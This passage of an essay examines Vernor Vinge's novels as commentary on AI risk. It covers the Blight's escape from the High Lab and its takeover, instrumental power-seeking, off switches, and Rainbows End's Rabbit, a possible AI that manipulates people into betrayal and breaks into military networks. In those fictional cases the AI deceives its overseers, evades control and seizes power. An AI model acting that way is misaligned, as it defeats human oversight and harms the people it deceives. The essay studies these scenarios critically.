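As Pham dies, the remnant of Old One lets him know that his memories, which he had feared were invented, are real. Across the flooded region, starships stop, machine minds fail and thousands of civilisations collapse. Trillions of people die, most of whom had never heard of the Olsndots. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel "bracingly chill in its ultimate implications", and the destruction caused by the victory is a good reason to agree.

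*An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* complains that the characters guess at Countermeasure's purpose for nearly the whole book and then learn it in about two sentences. The secrecy also obscures how much the rescue depends on the novel's setting. It requires adjustable physics, a machine left behind by unknown beings, and help from a Power. That Power, Old One, had refused to help while it felt safe, and in its last minutes it offered vengeance as the motive that Ravna would best understand. Without the Zones, the Blight would win, and nothing the human characters do in the first half of the book would have slowed it much.

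### Cruel or indifferent?

Writers on AI risk often argue that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it would pursue its own goal and people would be in the way or made of useful material. Readers disagree about whether the Blight fits that argument.

Some see the Blight as a power-seeker with no moral regard for lesser life, which sacrifices whole civilisations whenever it expects to gain. Much in the prologue supports this reading. The Blight thinks of the fleeing crew as microbes, and once it believes the danger has passed, it doesn't care that a few humans got away. Vinge considered including a stronger line, which asked what emotion a fungus needs, since it "simply spreads". He cut it because Countermeasure also looks like a fungus, and nothing in the note about the cut suggests that he had changed his mind about the Blight.

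Others think the Blight is far worse than indifferent. Nearly all Powers leave the Beyond alone because they gain nothing by expanding into Zones where they cannot function properly, but the Blight expands anyway. On this view, it wants to do horrible things to thinking beings, even at a great loss of efficiency, so it is a poor model of an indifferent optimiser. The prologue has some support for this too, since the Blight finds the humans' escape attempt "amusing".

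The second group is right about the Blight's goals, though I would not call those goals sadistic on this evidence. Much of what it does has a practical purpose. It steals archives and searches the upper Beyond to find the thing that once destroyed it, and it uses captured populations to act in places where it cannot go. But in the prologue it also means to regain "the dominion of five billion years before", so it appears to want to rule other minds as an end in itself. An AI that took over because control is useful for almost any goal would behave much like the Blight, but for a different reason. The novel cannot show that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal would do the same.

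*A Fire Upon the Deep* explains little about how an AI comes to have bad goals. The Blight is already hostile when the researchers wake it, and they do not train it or try to give it values. Unlike the superintelligence Vinge's essays would predict, it does not keep improving itself. An intelligence firm on the Net reports that the Blight shows no sign of internal change and is in some ways less than a Power. The firm finds this frightening because other Powers move on, while the Blight may never lose interest in the Beyond.

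The prologue has become a kind of shorthand in discussions of AI risk. *Prologue or A Fire Upon the Deep or Vernor Vinge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss AI risk among other causes, consists largely of lines from it, starting with the humans "playing with the flames". Other readers contrast the novel with Stross's *Accelerando*, where superintelligence arrives when people convert the inner planets into an enormous mass of computing hardware. They say that in Vinge's book the right program is enough, which is nearly true, but the program also needs machines that can work only in the Transcend. The recipes had lain harmless for five billion years until someone built those machines.

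### The companion novels

Vinge wrote two more novels in this universe. In *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set some 30,000 years earlier, everyone lives in the Slow Zone, and as *A Finite Future* points out, they take its limits for the way the universe is. One society makes up for the lack of AI with Focus, an infection that turns experts into obsessive specialists who translate, program and analyse data for their owners. In *The Children of the Sky* (2011), the refugees from the High Lab, used to near-superhuman machines, are stuck with a ship's computer that can barely help them. They find programming by hand humiliating, expect the machine to produce a cure for a disease on request, and rebel when it doesn't. Readers in 2026 compare both books with life among language models. The comparison seems to me to fit *The Children of the Sky* better, because the refugees' dependence on their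 tools needs no special physics, whereas the Focused are enslaved human beings whom Vinge invented for a world where AI cannot exist.

### Stories as evidence

In his 2007 essay "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had come to the subject through Vinge, warned against treating fiction as a forecast, which is tempting given such resemblances. A forecaster has to spread probability over many possible outcomes, while a storyteller picks one and fills it with detail. The detail makes that outcome easy to remember and to mistake for a likely one.

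Vinge's notes show that he shaped events to suit the story. In revision, he changed the timing so that the freighter leaves at the moment of the Blight's birth, and he made the researchers treasure hunters because the war plot didn't work. The frigate's crew lose because he gave their ship a sensor that could not be switched off, but he could as easily have given them a better ship. These plot choices are not evidence of how often a real laboratory would lose control of a machine.

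The best defence of such examples is that they can refute a claim of certainty. If someone says that a careful team with an isolated laboratory and an off switch must be safe, the novel's High Lab shows one way such a team could fail, and even an unlikely way is enough to refute the claim. Two steps in that failure, the laser attack and the Blight's final growth, which takes seconds, depend on the fictional Transcend. But under real physics, a team could still take safety advice from the system it is studying, or judge that system by reports the system can alter.

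## Rainbows End (2006): mind control and a possible AI on the eve of the singularity

Vinge set *Rainbows End* in San Diego in 2025, under ordinary physics. In a December 2008 interview with Locus, he called the book "an entirely straightforward extrapolation" of trends already under way. Its characters wear computers in their clothes, and contact lenses that lay images over whatever they look at. Cars drive themselves. James Pulizzi explains in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the novel's governments require a Secure Hardware Environment in every computer, which lets the US Department of Homeland Security monitor any processor and take it over if necessary.

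The reader learns about this world along with Robert Gu, a celebrated poet and a cruel man. New treatments have cured his Alzheimer's disease and made him look young, but he can no longer write poetry. He goes back to high school to learn how to live in 2025, and he wants his gift back badly enough to commit treason.

### The nougat test and the raid

In the prologue, Vinge describes a weapons test that almost nobody notices. In July, a virus with hardly any symptoms infects people around the Mediterranean. In September, a football stadium in Lahore shows an advertisement for honeyed nougat, and three minutes later nougat sales jump. Amateur analysts study the advertisement and conclude that the jump was a coincidence. Günberk Braun, an EU intelligence agent, has disease specialists test everything else shown at half-time. They find that the craving for nougat comes from a dating-service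 advertisement with a distracting pattern of lines, and affects people who have caught one strain of the virus.

The weapon works in two stages. An infection prepares people without their knowledge, and an image later triggers the effect, in one person by email or in billions by broadcast. Braun at first fears that someone is developing a way to kill on command. But a test of such a weapon would not need an effect nearly as precise as a craving for nougat, so his analysts conclude that someone is close to mind control, which the characters call YGBM, or "You Gotta Believe Me".

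Braun takes his discovery to Alfred Vaz, a senior Indian intelligence officer who is secretly behind the test. Vaz has been hiding the project in San Diego's biology laboratories for three years. To keep control of the investigation, he helps Braun and a Japanese colleague, Keiko Mitsuri, hire an anonymous fixer to break into the labs, and plans to feed the fixer false information. The fixer appears online as a rabbit in a top hat.

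Rabbit recruits people by finding out what they most want. It promises to restore Robert's ability to write poetry if he betrays his daughter-in-law Alice, an American officer. It also uses a group of elderly academics who want to stop the university library from shredding its books as it scans them. Rabbit stirs up two rival fan communities, and while they riot outside the library, Robert and the academics carry devices into the labs.

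Rabbit then tries to steal Vaz's research. Braun stops it by revoking the digital certificates it depends on, which halts trains and aircraft across Europe and brings down the network in San Diego. Vaz tries to ship his experimental mice to Guatemala, and Robert and his granddaughter Miri go after the mice. Xiu Xiang, a retired computer scientist, uses a gadget she built in shop class to flash a call for help off the haze in the night sky, and the marines land.

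Vaz fails to gain control of anyone's mind, but some of the mice escape. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Vaz escapes justice and his fate stays unclear. Pulizzi credits the victory to the free sharing of information and constant networking that Vaz fears. Pulizzi is half right, since the public network is down when Xiang sends her message, but a weather analyst on reserve duty spots it because thousands of people are searching the same data.

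### Vaz's argument

In the first chapter, Vaz reasons that modern states grow rich by educating hundreds of millions of people and giving them "credible freedom" to be creative, but that the same creativity makes mass killing easier (Vinge 2006). In the 20th century, only a couple of countries could destroy the world. By the 2010s, regional and racial hate groups had the technology of mass death, and now cults and small gangs can get it. A dozen lines of research could soon put such weapons within reach of "anyone having a bad hair day".

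Vaz does not think the existing defences can keep up. Governments have restrained one another, settled many real grievances and learned to check every shipping container, and no city has been lost in more than five years. But none of this reliably stops a lone attacker who has no demands and needs no container. Vaz concludes that humanity can survive and stay creative only if someone controls what people believe. He would infect whole populations, broadcast a few transmissions that everyone would see, and put the world under his own "adult supervision".

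Arithmetic shows why he is afraid. Suppose eight billion people each had a weapon that could destroy civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year. On average, eight people would use it every year, and the chance of a year with no attack would be about one in three thousand. If everyone were a hundred times less likely to attack, there would still be an attack about every twelve years on average. In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (2006), Vinge asked how many days civilisation would have left once such a weapon cost thirty or forty dollars. He thought Vaz was probably right about how close the world of the novel had come to that point, though he considered the terrorism of 2006 less frightening than the nuclear standoff of the 1970s and 1980s.

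The arithmetic assumes that no defence works and that each person decides independently. Even if both are true, Vaz's plan does not follow. He believes dangerous technologies get cheaper and spread, and YGBM is one. Rabbit nearly steals it less than a year after the main breakthrough. Vaz could reply that once he controlled everyone, nobody would want to copy it, but he would have to reach everyone before the first leak.

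Vaz would also make his own mistakes impossible to correct, because people who had to believe him could not point them out. In the novel, other people catch them. Schoolchildren in Algiers report an epidemic that the official alert system had missed. The embarrassment leads the EU to send in Braun, whose exercises uncover the nougat test. Vaz also chooses Rabbit because he wrongly thinks he can manage it.

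The plan may even destroy the creativity it is meant to protect. Pulizzi quotes Vinge as saying that people need at least the illusion of freedom to be "happy and creative to make the economy go", and that the illusion may have to come closer to real freedom than any society has managed. Vaz has no evidence that people under YGBM would feel free and keep inventing. His premises give a reason to consider drastic measures, but not to put one man in charge of everyone's beliefs. Someone who accepted them all could still support a much more limited plan, such as a treatment that removed only the wish to commit mass murder and was controlled by several governments.

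Vinge gave his own answer in a 2008 interview, which David Orban published after Vinge's death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). He said that suppressing a technology usually leaves it to elites or the military, and leaves the planning to "self-appointed experts who are often self-selected for incompetence". He preferred to rely on the hundreds of millions of people online, most of them well-meaning, who he thought together know more than any elite. This is a good reply to Vaz's claim to be the right supervisor, but a weaker one to his fear, because a wise majority cannot necessarily stop one person with a cheap weapon. The novel's conventional defences are also dangerous, since the force that the marines launch over San Diego includes nuclear weapons.

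### What is Rabbit?

Braun bets that Rabbit is a fourteen-year-old show-off. European analysts estimate a 75 per cent probability that the mind behind the image is in North America, and some of their colleagues later suspect China. Pulizzi states as fact that Rabbit is an emergent AI, but Vinge told Farrell that the novel contains no sure answer.

The first evidence that Rabbit is an AI is how much it does at once. In a single evening it steers a riot, breaks into a military network and sends Robert's group a handbook, with maps and an appendix on impressing Homeland Security, just before Miri cuts their cable. Yet Robert thinks the handbook looks hurriedly written by a gang of semi-literates, which would also fit a human employing many people. Vinge described Rabbit as an extreme case of something ordinary in the book. Vaz also seems impossibly capable, but he has a staff, and about 25 marines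 can watch over the south-western United States because thousands of analysts support them.

Rabbit's vanity and childish jokes are poor evidence that it is a person. Vinge admitted to Farrell that a fugitive with Rabbit's abilities would realistically change its appearance and mannerisms so thoroughly that ordinary people could see no pattern, and readers would not recognise it from one scene to the next. Writing a character more capable than the author is an old difficulty, and Vinge handled it by giving Rabbit a fixed manner borrowed from the trickster gods of folklore.

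The best evidence that Rabbit is an AI comes when Braun revokes its certificates. These are the digital credentials that establish trust between machines in the novel, and everything needs them, from airliners to the parts of a single processor. Rabbit's most important certificates all depend on one authority, Credit Suisse. Just before the revocation, Vinge explains that a human Rabbit would lose its files but keep what was in its "natural mind", while an AI would have nothing left. Rabbit's attention then dwindles. Its image freezes and tilts, its replies lag by two seconds, and its last word, faint and far away, is "help".

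Justin Alexander, on his website The Alexandrian, interprets the revocation scene as the death of a brain. He thinks Rabbit arose spontaneously from the book's system of subcontracting, in which strangers do small parts of jobs whose purpose they may not know. That would fit the 1993 essay's idea that networks could "wake up", which Alexander says was the one route Vinge had not yet used in fiction. He calls his theory a gut feeling, but it explains the scene well. A person who suddenly lost every tool would also vanish from the screen, but would have less reason to call for help.

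The epilogue makes this reading harder to accept. Carlos Rivera, a librarian in Robert's group, suffered seizures caused by military training. Weeks after the raid, a new treatment from researchers in Turkey and Indonesia cures him, as Rabbit had promised, and his negotiations for the library go suspiciously well. He suspects that Rabbit is hiding. If he is right, then by the test Vinge set earlier, Rabbit was either human or an AI with backup resources. It could have been such an AI, since it held certificates from other authorities and had programs filing legal appeals against the revocations. Robert, who had accepted losing his poetry, ends the book wondering, "What if I can have it all?"

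Shmoop's study guide *What's Up With the Ending?* suggests that this line may have been meant to set up a sequel. Vinge wanted to write one. He told Farrell that he had theories about Rabbit that he hoped to put in writing, and that the escaped mice might do strange things. In 2008 he told *Locus* that the book "cries out for a sequel" but that waiting ten years might be good for it. He never published one.

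### A slow approach and a sudden one

Vinge told Farrell that people could foresee the kind of singularity in *Rainbows End* years ahead, because it grows out of phones, networks and cheap embedded computers. He said the change might look abrupt if somebody "got AI right". He told Orban that a slow transition would give people time to influence the outcome and perhaps become more intelligent themselves.

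He also found a "hard take-off", in which everything happens in about a hundred hours, frightening, and thought it more plausible than most of his friends did. He repeated his comparison with the rise of humans among the animals and added a newer example, the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he remembered it, reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world within about twenty minutes. The worm shows how fast a program can spread, but it did not become more intelligent as it spread, so it is weak evidence of how fast a mind could improve itself.

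The slow approach in the novel does not make Rabbit easy to control. Mitsuri insists from the start on plans to destroy it in case it proves more capable than they think. The off switch works, but Braun expects using it to throw a tenth of Europe's trust system into chaos. Unlike the researchers in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Braun knows that he needs to switch the system off, but he hesitates because so much else depends on the same certificates.

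In a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described a scenario in which nobody ever learns to write the software for AI, though he still expected the Singularity. Ever larger projects fail, customers stop paying for faster chips they cannot use, and hardware progress stalls as well. He joked that in 2040 old nerds would wander around retirement homes asking where the Singularity was.

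He sketched three futures from there. In one, nuclear powers again threaten each other with destruction, and civilisation ends in a single "bad afternoon". In the hopeful "Golden Age", people with education and good communications behave more wisely than their elites. In the third, which he found more plausible than the Golden Age, disasters and recoveries alternate for thousands of years. Because civilisation has only one planet to learn from, he urged cheaper access to space and self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth.

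Vinge offered *Rainbows End* as a possible illustration of the Golden Age, "depending on how one interprets the evidence of incipiently transhuman players". In the novel, three intelligence services hire a contractor called Rabbit. If Rabbit is human, the book is about people with very good tools, but if it is an AI, the Singularity may already have begun.

According to the Long Now Foundation's summary (2007), Vinge also told his audience that he was not convinced AIs would exterminate people. He thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup that can function without a massive network. Xiang does something like this when she improvises her signal. When an audience member asked how long AIs might be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, Vinge's quick answer was "About four hours," which would leave people no time to correct anything.

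### The real 2025

When the novel came out, Colin Harvey wrote in Strange Horizons that it felt "set twenty years too early", because Vinge underestimated how much people resist change. The blog post *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* (2025) largely agrees. It notes that augmented reality exists but is not part of everyday life, and suggests that the world may look more like the book by the 2040s or 2050s. It also credits Vinge with foreseeing the power of online fandoms and the fight over digitising books. Driverless taxis also operate in several American cities.

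Even the shredding has a real counterpart. Stewart Brand noted in his review of the novel, *Vinge's Singular Vision* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), that Google took more care with the books it scanned. But a US federal court recorded in a June 2025 ruling that the AI company Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, had them cut up and scanned, and discarded the paper.

Vinge's least accurate prediction in the novel was that people would take hard questions to other people. His characters use "answer boards" and pools of human analysts, but by 2026 many people ask an AI model instead. The machine route to the Singularity has therefore advanced faster than the networked crowds he favored in this book.

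Writers on AI risk seldom cite *Rainbows End*, even though Vinge put the whole text online for free (Boing Boing, 2007). *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* (2026), a LessWrong post that looks for lessons about current AI in his fiction, covers only the three space novels. One likely reason is that the villain of *Rainbows End* is human and Rabbit may not be an AI. Another is that YGBM needs a virus, whereas worries about persuasive AI mostly concern what a system could achieve by talking. Rabbit is the better example for that debate, because it gets Robert to betray his family with only a promise.
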